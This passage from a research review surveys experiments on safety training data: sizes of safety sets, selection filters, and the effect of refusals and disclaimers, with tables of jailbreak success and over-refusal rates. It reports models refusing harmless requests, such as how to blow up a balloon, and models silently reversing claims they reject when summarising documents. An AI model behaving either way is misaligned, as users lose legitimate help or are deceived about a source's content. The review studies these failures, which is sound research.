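This comparison changed both the content and the number of examples. Separating their effects would require a run with 248 random Alpaca examples, or one with thousands of triggers. A smaller experiment in the paper partly separates them. When the researchers trained on looser paraphrases of the triggers, refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56% and 60.34%, about the level of the Alpaca model. Assuming one paraphrase per trigger, a few hundred loosely related requests did roughly as badly as 22,000 generic ones. The benefit therefore seems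 to come from how closely the harmless requests match the harmful ones.

The generic run did so badly that its result may be unreliable. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers should not refuse nearly every school mathematics problem, and the models in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* did not. Too little weight on the Alpaca data is unlikely to be the cause, because the formula as written adds up the losses instead of averaging them, which would give 22,000 examples about 89 times the weight of 248.

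The gap also depends on the training method. When the researchers used reinforcement learning with an automatic safety reward, the Alpaca model refused no mathematics problems. It still refused 67% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests, compared with 18% for the trigger model. But the Alpaca model answered only 8.22% of SorryBench's harmful requests, while the trigger model answered 25.33%. All these figures come from a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss unusual or partial refusals.

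### 700 examples chosen by a drop in refusal

Developers can also choose among the harmful examples. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for those that would best repair a reasoning model's safety. They trained a small classifier to estimate, from the model's internal state at any token, how likely the model was to refuse. In poorly aligned models, this refusal score rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request, levelled off, and then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

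Their selection method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, measures the size of that drop:

$$\mathrm{MS}=I-I'$$

Here $I$ is the refusal score at its plateau during the reasoning and $I'$ is the score at the end. A request that scores 0.9 at the plateau and 0.2 at the end has a drop of 0.7. The method keeps the examples with the largest drops, on the theory that the model already leans towards refusing these requests and needs little training to refuse them.

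The researchers chose 700 examples from a pool of about 40,000 taken from WildJailbreak. They compared training on these 700 with training on the whole pool and on examples selected by two other filters, a keyword search for unsafe cases and a safety classifier. The two starting models had 8 and 7 billion parameters.

| Training set | Examples | JailbreakBench: 8B | JailbreakBench: 7B | WildJailbreak: 8B | WildJailbreak: 7B |
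|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Whole pool | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword filter | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Safety classifier | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Cliff-as-a-Judge | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the improvement but left attack success rates two to six times as high as training on the full pool did. Yin and colleagues call the results comparable, but the difference matters to a developer who cares about the last few percent.

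The small set did well despite much less training. With one epoch in batches of four, 700 examples give 175 updates and 40,000 give 10,000. Less training might also explain why the small set harmed reasoning slightly less. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 42.7% to 41.7% after training on the 700 examples and to 40.7% after training on the full pool.

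The comparison lacks a random sample of 700 examples. Zhang and colleagues had found that about 1,000 safety examples were enough for a similar model without this kind of selection, so a random 700 might have done nearly as well. The other two filters kept 8 and 31 times as many examples, so their results don't show how a random 700 would have performed. The comparison also doesn't test for over-refusal, which matters because the method selects examples purely to strengthen refusal.

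The evidence is stronger for the idea behind the method than for the selection itself. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens. Switching off the heads that most suppressed refusal brought attack success below 10% with no further training. If the model can already recognise most harmful requests, a few hundred examples could plausibly be enough to change how it responds to them. *STAR-1: Safer Alignment of Reasoning LLMs with 1K Data* (2025) also reflects the hope of repairing reasoning models with little data.

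### 5,406 clear pairs against 63,094

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) report a comparison that does include subsets of equal size. They trained with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 63,094 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They filtered it to the 5,406 pairs in which one answer is explicitly safe and the other explicitly unsafe.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on increasing amounts of data from each source and tested it with refusal suppression, a jailbreak that discourages the usual wording of a refusal. Before this training, the model answered 34.9% of the harmful requests. The numbers of updates below are calculated from two epochs of training in batches of 256 examples.

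| Pairs | Updates, roughly | Attack success: original pairs | Attack success: filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 4 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (original) or 5,406 (filtered) | 40 | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 156 | 16.3% | |
| 40,000 | 313 | 12.2% | |
| 63,094 | 493 | 9.9% | |

Training on 2,000 filtered pairs worked about as well as training on 40,000 original ones. At around 5,000 pairs, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against the model trained on filtered pairs and 25.0% of the time against the one trained on original pairs. These two models had nearly the same amount of training and differed in very little except which pairs they used, so the result is strong evidence that the filter helped.

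Guan and colleagues warn that larger sets also got more training steps, because they kept the number of epochs fixed. The extra steps can't explain why the filtered set beat the full one, which got about twelve times as many, but they do make the improvement down each column of the table hard to interpret. A model trained on 100 pairs got only a step or so, and would probably have changed little however good the pairs were. Training longer on the same pairs might have produced some of the gains that seem to come from more data.

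The filter probably worked because a preference pair only ranks two answers. If both are unsafe, the model learns to prefer the less harmful one, which is still harmful. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a similar problem in supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers added existing public safety data, including the preferred answers from two preference datasets, to their 300,000 generic examples, the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered rose from 59.1% to 66.0%. They suspected that many of the preferred answers were merely better than the alternatives. The success rate of hand-written jailbreaks did fall, from 66.0% to 27.3%, but the added data included jailbreaks from the same collection as that test.

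With the filtered pairs, the small Qwen model's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 47.6% to 69.2%, so part of its near-perfect safety may be indiscriminate caution. On Llama-3.1-8B, the filtered pairs did better than the full set on every measure. Attack success was zero on both jailbreaks, against 2.9% and 12.5% with the full set, and over-refusal was slightly lower (8.8% against 9.2%). The runs with 500 pairs or more used a single seed, but chance could not plausibly explain a gap of 25 points.

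### When more safety data kept helping

Within each column of the table above, more pairs almost always meant fewer harmful answers, and in the filtered column harmful answers were still falling when the data ran out. A developer who can get more pairs of the better kind doesn't have to choose between a better filter and a larger set.

In the scaling experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale*, the combined safety score passed 95% only with up to 60,000 safety examples, whereas Yin and colleagues used 700. Both teams drew their examples from the same dataset, WildJailbreak. Two differences between their tasks probably account for most of the gap.

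Yin and colleagues started with reasoning models that answered between 19% and 38% of harmful requests. The models' internal states suggested that they often leaned towards refusing. The larger experiment used a Llama 2 model with no instruction tuning, along with generic data from which refusals had been removed. That model had to learn to refuse, while the reasoning models mostly had to stop suppressing refusals.

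The second difference is the stricter standard for success, since the combined score also counted refusals of harmless requests against the model.

The larger set did little harm to general ability either. With 200,000 safety examples added to 300,000 generic ones, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 75.9% to 74.6% and the MT-Bench score rose from 5.84 to 6.29. The main argument for a small set is therefore the cost of collecting and training on a large one.

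### What the generic data does to safety

None of the comparisons so far tests safety examples against additional generic ones. Guan and colleagues trained models that allow this comparison, though for a different purpose. They trained one version of each of three starting models on the 5,406 filtered pairs and another on 20,000 examples from the cleaned Alpaca set. The figures below are averages over the three models, and AIM is a jailbreak that uses role play.

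| | Attack success: AIM | Attack success: refusal suppression | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 41.1% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| After 20,000 generic examples | 73.5% | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| After 5,406 safety pairs | 2.7% | 1.7% | 27.7% |
| After the safety pairs, then the generic examples | 43.6% | 14.9% | 17.5% |

The generic examples made the models less safe, while the safety pairs made them much safer. The comparison is confounded because the models were trained on the safety pairs with DPO and on the generic examples with supervised fine-tuning. But a difference in efficiency between the methods would not explain why the two kinds of data moved attack success in opposite directions. Generic training also undid much of the earlier safety training, although models that had received safety training remained safer than those that had not.

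Mixing safety examples with generic data doesn't remove the conflict between safety and general ability. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined about 4,000 safety examples with one of three generic sets: LIMA, OpenOrca (older language tasks with answers from GPT-4) or UltraChat (synthetic conversations). The mixture with LIMA gave the biggest gain in safety but also the biggest loss of general ability. The mixture with OpenOrca preserved the most ability but gave a smaller gain in safety.

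LIMA was much smaller than the other sets, so its careful selection may not explain the safety gain. The researchers used all 1,030 LIMA examples but sampled 10,000 each from OpenOrca and UltraChat, so safety examples made up about 80% of the LIMA mixture and under 30% of the others. Their next experiment suggests that this difference is enough to explain the gain. They held the safety data at 4,000 examples and raised the OpenOrca data from 4,000 to 20,000. As the generic share grew, the models kept more of their general ability and gained less safety.

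A third comparison leaves out the generic data, which in the mixed runs was 12,000 OpenOrca examples. It covers three models that were already instruction-tuned and two ways of training them, updating all the weights or only those added by LoRA.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe answers | MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe answers | MT-Bench | Mistral-7B: unsafe answers | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
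| None | 40.05% | 7.65 | 18.30% | 7.43 | 56.70% | 6.55 |
| Safety only, all weights | 0.05% | 6.64 | 0.05% | 6.06 | 0.00% | 3.08 |
| Safety and generic, all weights | 16.25% | 6.80 | 15.30% | 7.10 | 29.35% | 5.83 |
| Safety only, LoRA | 7.80% | 7.64 | 0.45% | 7.31 | 7.15% | 6.20 |

All three models were less safe when trained on the safety data plus 12,000 generic examples than on the safety data alone, even though the mixed runs had four times as many updates. The generic examples did protect general ability when the researchers updated every weight. Without them, Llama's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, or at all. The researchers read some outputs and found that these models often refused harmless instructions.

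Training with LoRA on 4,000 safety examples and no generic data gave most of the safety with little loss of ability. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the LoRA update acting on directions in the model's internal space that barely overlap with the ones the model already used. Whatever the reason, generic data in a mixture partly protects against damage from the training method, and a gentler method may need less of it. The results don't include an over-refusal rate for the LoRA models, so some of their safety could come from refusing too much, as it did in other models.

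### A curated set of 25,000

A curated set can be large. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with about 100,000 patient-doctor exchanges from a consultation website. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the doctors' answers for safety on a five-point scale, and only 27.7% got one of the two safest grades.

The model then rewrote 45,000 of the answers. Five clinicians put 25,000 of the rewritten answers through three rounds of review each, and sent failures back for another revision or corrected them by hand. This curation took about 75,000 individual reviews and was very different from the kind behind LIMA's thousand examples or Yin and colleagues' 700.

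Shi and colleagues used the 25,000 reviewed examples partly as a guide for selecting more. Their pool held another 25,000: the remaining 20,000 rewritten answers, which no clinician had checked, and 5,000 original answers with high-risk ratings. The method gives each candidate $z^j$ a weight $\sigma_j$ and solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\omega}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\left(\theta^{*}(\omega);z_{\mathrm{safe}}^{i}\right),\qquad \theta^{*}(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z^{j})$$

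The inner problem, on the right, trains the model on the weighted candidates. The outer problem adjusts the weights, through the parameters $\omega$, so that the trained model predicts the $M$ reviewed answers well. In practice, the researchers solve an approximation and add a penalty that stops a few examples from taking most of the weight, because the rest would then be almost impossible to rank.

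The method kept the top 20,000 of the 25,000 candidates, and a random baseline kept the same number. A GPT-4 judge graded the answers to 466 patient questions, and the safe rate is the share it graded as safe.

| Training set | Examples | Llama-3.1-8B: safe rate | Qwen3-8B: safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 25,000 | 57.30% | 79.83% |
| Random | 20,000 | 62.88% | 81.76% |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 20,000 | 63.09% | 81.97% |
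| SEAL (same approach, no penalty) | 20,000 | 64.67% | 82.62% |
| New method | 20,000 | 69.31% | 85.62% |

The new method beat random selection by 6.4 points on one model and 3.9 on the other, but the researchers used a single seed. Scores can also change for reasons other than answer quality. The Llama model trained on a random 20,000 examples scored 5.6 points higher than the one trained on the whole pool, even though both sets have the same mix of good and bad answers. That difference must come from less training or from chance, and it is nearly as large as the new method's lead over random selection.

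The pool also suited the method unusually well, because exactly a fifth of it consisted of known bad answers and the method was set to remove a fifth of the pool. Developers with real data seldom know what share to discard.

The final experiment gives better evidence about curated data as a whole, because every run has the same number of training steps. The researchers pooled the 25,000 reviewed examples with the 20,000 selected ones and varied how often training drew from this pool instead of from 50,000 unscreened exchanges. Health scores come from HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians.

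| Share drawn from the curated set | Llama-3.1-8B: safe rate | Health score | Qwen3-8B: safe rate | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.98% | 19.94% | 69.74% | 33.46% |
| 25% | 42.71% | 20.51% | 71.89% | 33.89% |
| 50% | 55.58% | 21.28% | 78.54% | 34.20% |
| 75% | 64.16% | 20.10% | 82.62% | 33.19% |
| 100% | 74.68% | 19.80% | 86.27% | 33.02% |

With equal training and sets of similar size, the curated data nearly doubled Llama's rate of safe responses. Medical ability hardly changed, and was highest with an even mixture. Few comparisons of curated and uncurated data control the amount of training this well. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten most or all of the curated answers, while doctors had written the others. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the rewriting, and less from the selection.

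The scale for the safe rate also favours cautious answers. A refusal gets a grade of 1, and a cautious answer with warnings and general information gets a 2. Both count as safe, and most answers from the trained models got a 2. The instructions for rewriting the training data called for much the same kind of answer, with clear uncertainty, no definitive diagnoses, and a recommendation to see a professional where appropriate. Clinicians who judged 480 of the answers without knowing which model had written them agreed with the judge's safe-or-unsafe label in 88.8% of cases, so the labels are reasonably sound. But the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing dangerous advice and how much from adding warnings to it.

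## Keeping, removing or rewriting disclaimers and refusals

To measure what a warning or refusal contributes to training, researchers have to change only that part of the data. Six studies from 2023 to 2026 come close to this. In some, researchers deleted every example with a cautious answer, while in others they kept the examples and changed the wording.

### How the disclaimers got in

Many open instruction datasets, including ShareGPT and the safety examples of Bianchi and colleagues, take their answers from a company's chatbot, so they reproduce its habits.

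Disclaimers also appear in data unrelated to safety. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined CRAFTSG, a set of 26,346 questions about Singapore with answers from GPT-4. After checking hundreds of the answers by hand, they estimated that about 15% mention being an AI or having out-of-date knowledge, because GPT-4 had answered without a web search. When asked about current events at Marina Bay, GPT-4 would typically explain that its knowledge ended in early 2023, decline to list current events, describe the regular ones and recommend an official source.

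That caveat was accurate for GPT-4, but a newer model with a search tool would learn to claim limits it doesn't have if it were trained on it. This is one good reason to treat such text as noise.

Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *The Poison of Alignment*, gave another reason for removal. They merged conversations from GoatChat, a chatbot app with over 3 million users, with an open dataset called Guanaco. Most of the "aligned" answers, in which the assistant held back, gave users little of the information they wanted, even though the requests were often appropriate. The researchers wanted a model that answers as informatively as possible, so they removed these examples.

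Other curators see the same sentences as safety training. Li and colleagues call them "identity calibration", because they identify the model as an AI system, and suspect that this helps it keep refusing harmful requests. The two views are compatible, because an answer can be useless to the person who asked about Marina Bay and still affect how a model trained on it responds to a question about explosives.

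### Removing a third of the data

Bekbayev and colleagues filtered out about a third of their dataset. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the data twice with the same settings, once with the aligned answers and once without, and compared the two models on four tests.

| Test | Before tuning | Tuned with aligned answers | Tuned without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
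| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

According to the abstract, aligned answers made the model worse by 4% to 33%. These percentages are relative to the lower score. Relative to the higher score, which is what "worse by" implies, the range is 4% to 25%. The largest relative difference comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. One model solved 15 and the other 20.

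The bigger problem is that Bekbayev and colleagues didn't report a baseline with a random third of the data removed. Both models trained for one epoch, so the model with a third less data also had about a third fewer updates. They had noticed that training for more than one epoch made their models worse, so less training may have helped by itself. In the last two rows, the untuned model beat both tuned ones on programming and reading, so the smaller dataset may simply have done less damage.

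They also didn't explain how they identified an aligned answer, and they didn't test any model on harmful requests. The experiment therefore can't show how much the removal reduced safety. Some of the lower scores might also reflect hedging or declining to answer instead of weaker reasoning. Examining the wrong answers could have settled this.

Later work gives little support to the "poison" idea. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, adding 200,000 safety examples hardly changed general ability. A larger removal experiment in 2026, with better controls, found a change in the opposite direction.

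### Removal with the dataset's size restored

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines a side effect of safety training in which models summarising a document sometimes alter a claim they disagree with, without telling the reader.

To measure this, the researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. In one pair, a large study concludes either that infants should sleep on their backs or that they should sleep on their stomachs. A faithful summary reports the claim as written, even when it is false. The summary may add a disclaimer that the claim looks wrong, as long as the disclaimer is clearly separate. If $F$ is the share of faithful summaries, the faithfulness gap is

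$$\Delta_{\text{faith}} = F(\text{claims the model accepts}) - F(\text{claims the model rejects})$$

A gap of zero means the model's own opinion makes no difference. All 22 models tested had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, when given a plain request for a summary. An automated judge labelled the summaries as faithful or not, and it agreed with the majority of five human raters on all 100 summaries in a sample.

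Zahraei and colleagues suspected the safety examples in Tulu 3, the open data and training recipe they used, so they removed those examples. They used a language model to identify conversations in which the assistant's answer showed safety behaviour, which included refusals, warnings, disclaimers, moral or legal reasoning, and redirection to a safer alternative. A sensitive subject alone was not enough. The filter relied on the content of the answers, whereas attribution methods estimate which examples caused a behaviour.

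The researchers kept only the conversations that the judge confidently classified as free of safety behaviour, then duplicated random ones until the dataset was back to its original size. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the full and filtered versions, using SFT and then preference training (DPO).

Restoring the dataset's size corrects the main fault of the 2023 experiment, because both models get the same number of examples and updates. But the filtered set has fewer distinct examples and more repetition. Filtering also removes the requests along with the answers, so whole subjects may become rarer. It also removes any harmless example that the judge couldn't classify with confidence. A control that removed random examples and resampled in the same way would have shown how much these changes matter. The filter also doesn't distinguish a refusal from a one-line caveat, so the results can't isolate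 the effect of disclaimers.

| Training | General ability | Safety | Gap: safety documents | Gap: facts and mathematics | Gap: contested opinions | Gap: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, full data | 67.4 | 88.2 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, filtered | 59.5 | 49.6 | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| SFT and DPO, full data | 64.3 | 80.1 | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| SFT and DPO, filtered | 59.1 | 48.4 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

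Safety collapsed, as expected, and general ability fell by 7.9 points after SFT and 5.2 after DPO. Zahraei and colleagues call these drops modest, but the drop after SFT is larger than any gain Bekbayev and colleagues reported from removing aligned answers. Repetition and lost variety could account for the whole drop, so it doesn't show that refusals make a model more capable. The safest conclusion is that removing cautious answers is not a reliable way to improve reasoning.

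The effect on faithfulness was smaller than the paper's conclusion suggests. On documents about health misinformation, social bias and similar subjects, the gap after SFT fell by 2.2 points (eight or nine of 386 documents), which could easily be chance. Two models released by Tulu 3's developers, one trained without safety data, differed by almost the same amount (10.8 against 8.5), so there may be a small real effect.

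After DPO, removing the safety examples cut the gap on these documents by 7.5 points, which is harder to dismiss. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety supervision is a primary driver of unfaithfulness in safety-related subjects. Yet about four-fifths of the gap remained, so either the judge missed much of the relevant data or most of the gap has another source. On facts and mathematics, the gap grew by 4.2 points, or about ten documents.

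They also tried changing the preference data instead of removing it. They repeated the DPO stage on Tulu 3's released SFT model with just 1,119 pairs, each with a faithful summary marked as preferred to an unfaithful one. The new model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model. Much of this improvement may come from leaving out the usual preference data, and the new pairs may have contributed little, because the SFT model they started from had a gap of only 6.3 points in a nearly identical test. They did not test the new model's safety or general ability.

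In this study, DPO raised the share of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model's summaries that silently reversed a rejected safety-related claim from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share of hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. A visible disclaimer would have been much better for the reader than a silent reversal.

Google's Gemma 3 12B faithfully summarised 86.9% of the documents with objectionable claims about social groups, often by reporting the claim and then disagreeing with it in a separate note. When the researchers instructed it to add no opinion or knowledge of its own, the notes disappeared and it summarised 60.6% of the documents faithfully.

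### Editing out the statements of being an AI

Li and colleagues changed much less of the data. They started with three models that already had safety training, since tuning such a model on harmless data often weakens its refusals. Llama 3 8B, for instance, gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of plain harmful requests before tuning, 15.3% after tuning on about 25,000 medical questions, and 4.1% after tuning on a similar number of the Singapore questions.

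One possible reason was the neat lists and headings in the Singapore answers. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers as plain paragraphs, and Llama 3 stayed just as safe. They then removed the identity statements from the rewritten answers, trying to preserve the rest of the meaning. In the table, "disguised" requests are harmful ones that an adversarial attack has altered.

| Singapore answers used for tuning | Llama 3: plain | Llama 3: disguised | Mistral: plain | Mistral: disguised | Qwen2: plain | Qwen2: disguised |
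|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 93.8% | 4.1% | 86.5% |
| With identity statements | 3.1% | 33.5% | 24.0% | 91.6% | 4.3% | 75.0% |
| Without identity statements | 39.3% | 90.4% | 38.0% | 94.0% | 5.8% | 83.2% |

Both tuned versions used the same requests and the same number of examples, and the edit affected only about one answer in seven. The difference between them is very large for Llama 3 but under 2 points on plain requests for Qwen2. The effect therefore depends heavily on the model, and Li and colleagues couldn't explain why with any confidence.

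The statements also helped preserve safety rather than raise it. Mistral became less safe after tuning even with the statements in place, but the drop was smaller than it was without them.

The name "identity calibration" implies an explanation that the experiment doesn't establish. GPT-4 usually followed the statement about being an AI by declining part of the request, as in the Marina Bay answer, so editing out the statements probably removed many of these small refusals too. The Singapore data may have protected Llama 3 because it gave the model continued practice at declining requests, regardless of the statements about being an AI. Training on a version of the data that kept "I am an AI" but dropped the refusals would separate the two explanations.

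One other result does favour the identity explanation. The researchers included an instruction to play a Singapore tourist guide in every training request. Llama 3 then gave unsafe answers 4.5% of the time if the training answers still contained identity statements, and 64.2% of the time if they did not. Apparently the assigned role seriously harmed safety only when nothing in the training answers contradicted it.

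Despite these results, Li and colleagues recommend using identity statements sparingly. They argue that frequent disclaimers make answers wordy and repetitive and make an AI system seem less capable than it is. This worry is reasonable, but they measured only the benefit of the statements, not their effect on answer length, user preference or over-refusal.

### Keeping the reasons and dropping the stock refusal

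A curator can also improve a cautious answer by rewriting it. *Refuse without Refusal* splits a typical refusal into a stock sentence that declines the request and the reasons for declining. The researchers took 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples and had a larger model produce several versions of each answer. They combined each version with the same 1,024 Alpaca examples and tuned four models that had not been instruction-tuned before.

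The table shows results for two of the models. The harmful requests come from a test called MaliciousInstruct and the harmless ones from XSTest.

| Form of the safe answers | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered | Mistral 7B: harmful answered | Mistral 7B: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 4% | 60% | 2% | 60% |
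| Stock refusal only | 2% | 48% | 1% | 56% |
| Reasons only | 6% | 71% | 6% | 75% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 5% | 80% | 8% | 83% |

Removing one stock sentence from Llama's training examples, leaving only the reasons for refusing, nearly doubled the share of harmless requests it answered. The model trained with the sentence refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained only on the reasons gave the steps. When asked how to blow up a house, the reasons-only model replied that this is illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help.

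That reply is still a refusal, but it contains only warnings. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether a model can learn safe behaviour from warnings without stock refusal phrases, and the model largely can.

The reasons-only models gave a few more harmful answers on this test. On four collections of harder harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, they answered about as many as the models trained on full refusals (20% against 21% for Llama, 15% against 16% for Mistral). Models trained on the stock sentence alone answered more (25% and 27%). This suggests that most of the protection comes from the reasons and most of the over-refusal from the stock sentence.

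Repeated wording is part of the problem. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reasons-only answer, Llama went from answering 71% of harmless requests to 44%, even though the phrase doesn't suggest refusal. The most likely explanation is that a fixed opening is an easy pattern to learn, and the model then repeats the pattern whenever a request contains a risky-looking word. Using 15 different wordings of the refusal sentence helped somewhat, and Llama answered 55%.

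In a further test, the researchers added the stock refusal only to answers to requests that contained a particular word. When the word was "steal", the model answered 52% of harmless requests containing it, down from 64%. The test included only 50 such requests, so the difference is six answers.

The stock refusals in the same study did no measurable harm to reasoning, which is relevant to the "poison" question. Averaged over six tests of general ability, Llama scored 54.1 after training on full refusals and 53.3 after training on reasons alone. Mistral scored 47.1 and 47.7, respectively.

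### Do rewritten answers last longer?

Developers often tune a model again after its safety training, so a safe answer is more useful if its effect survives the later tuning. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that models learn and lose stock refusals easily. Half of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B's answers to a sample of 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

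The researchers compared safety training on three kinds of answers: a single fixed refusal, the original safe answers in each dataset, and "natural" answers, written by an instruction-tuned model, that explain the harm in the particular request and redirect the user. They then tuned each model further on ordinary data. The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after that further tuning. The starting model varied by dataset.

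| Safety data | Fixed refusal | Original answers | Natural answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| SorryBench | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| BeaverTails | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Natural answers gave the safest model in every row, before and after the further tuning. But even the safest of these models gave harmful answers more than half of the time.

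The evidence that natural answers last longer is also weaker than it looks. With Do Not Answer, harmful answers rose by 30 points for the natural version and 26 for the fixed refusal. The original answers had the smallest rise in two of the three rows. Most of the advantage of natural answers therefore seems to come from a better starting point.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed refusal works like any other memorised sentence. In a separate experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal and an unrelated fixed sentence equally quickly, producing each almost perfectly within about 100 steps. They also measured the size of the gradient in the model's output layer, which was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, 26.2 for a fixed explanation and 7.3 for natural answers. A natural answer is already close to what the model would write, so learning it takes only a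 small change.

This measurement used a batch of only four requests. Natural answers also differ from fixed refusals in both length and content, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't separated the two effects.

The results seem at first to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, where repeated stock phrases protected a model during further tuning. The difference may be when the phrases appeared. The Singapore data included them in the later training, so the model kept learning them, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models learned refusals first and then trained on ordinary examples. If so, adding a modest number of cautious answers to every later dataset may protect a model more than improving the wording in the original one, though neither study tested this directly.

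### Warnings attached to bad examples

The rewritten refusals replace the harmful content with a warning. Keeping the content and adding a warning is very different, and Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this with insecure computer code.

Enkhbayar tuned Llama 3.2 3B on several mixtures of clean code and other material. One mixture presented insecure code as if it were correct, and another included the same kind of code with labels such as "DO NOT USE". The tuned models then had to write functions, such as database queries, that can be written securely or insecurely.

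| Material in the training mixture | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code, no warning | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with a warning | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions, as in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The model learned to include a warning in every output, but the warning otherwise made little difference to what it wrote. This makes sense because the tokens of the insecure code count towards the training loss like any others, and nothing in the loss marks them as something to avoid.

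Enkhbayar also looked for an explanation inside a different model, Gemma 2 2B. One feature associated with running code activated about equally strongly on insecure code with and without a warning, and far more weakly on secure code. This suggests that the model may handle describing a flaw and committing it in much the same way, though the evidence is indirect because it comes from another model.

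All six rates in the table are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests a test of about 30 prompts. The two main results would then be 25 and 23 out of 30. A test that small could easily miss a true difference of 20 points, so "no significant difference" is not evidence that the warning had no effect. But the gap between 76.7% and the untuned model's 16.7% is far too large to be chance. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of content, and the results might differ for dangerous advice in prose.

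Curators who keep answers because they contain a warning risk keeping dangerous ones. Some of those answers will refuse, but others will explain exactly how to do something dangerous and then advise against it. A model trained on the second kind may learn to do the same, and anyone measuring safety by counting disclaimers would see this as an improvement.

### Disclaimers alone against generic data

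None of these six studies selects examples by their disclaimers alone and compares them with added generic data. The two closest studies each cover a different half of that comparison.

Li and colleagues isolate something close to a disclaimer, but they add no generic examples in its place. Zahraei and colleagues replace the cautious examples with extra copies of the remaining data, which in effect compares cautious examples with more generic training at an equal budget. The cautious examples do much better on safety, 88.2 to 49.6 after SFT. But they were not a small, specially chosen set, the added generic data were repeats rather than new examples, and refusals may have accounted for most of the difference.

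A direct test would train one copy of a model on helpful answers that include a caveat and another copy on a larger number of new, ordinary answers, with the same number of updates for both. The model would need to be one that hasn't already learned to refuse. Otherwise, as with Llama 3 and the Singapore questions, the caveats might only be preserving someone else's safety training.

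## Removing suspected examples and retraining

A curator who deletes every cautious answer has to decide in advance what caution looks like. Researchers can also start from a behaviour in a trained model and work backwards to the examples that taught it, which they call training data attribution. To check an attribution, they act on it:

1. They score every training example for how much it probably contributed to the behaviour.
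2. They remove the examples with the highest scores.
3. They train the same starting model again on the rest.
4. They compare the result with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

As in the selection studies, the random baseline has to be the same size as the filtered set. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had a language model remove suspect conversations from 1,000 UltraChat examples. On multiple-choice tests of misbehaviour, this worked much better than discarding a random half of the data. The results were mixed when the random cut removed as many examples as the model did, and the benefit was unclear in open-ended audits.

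### Four ways to score an example

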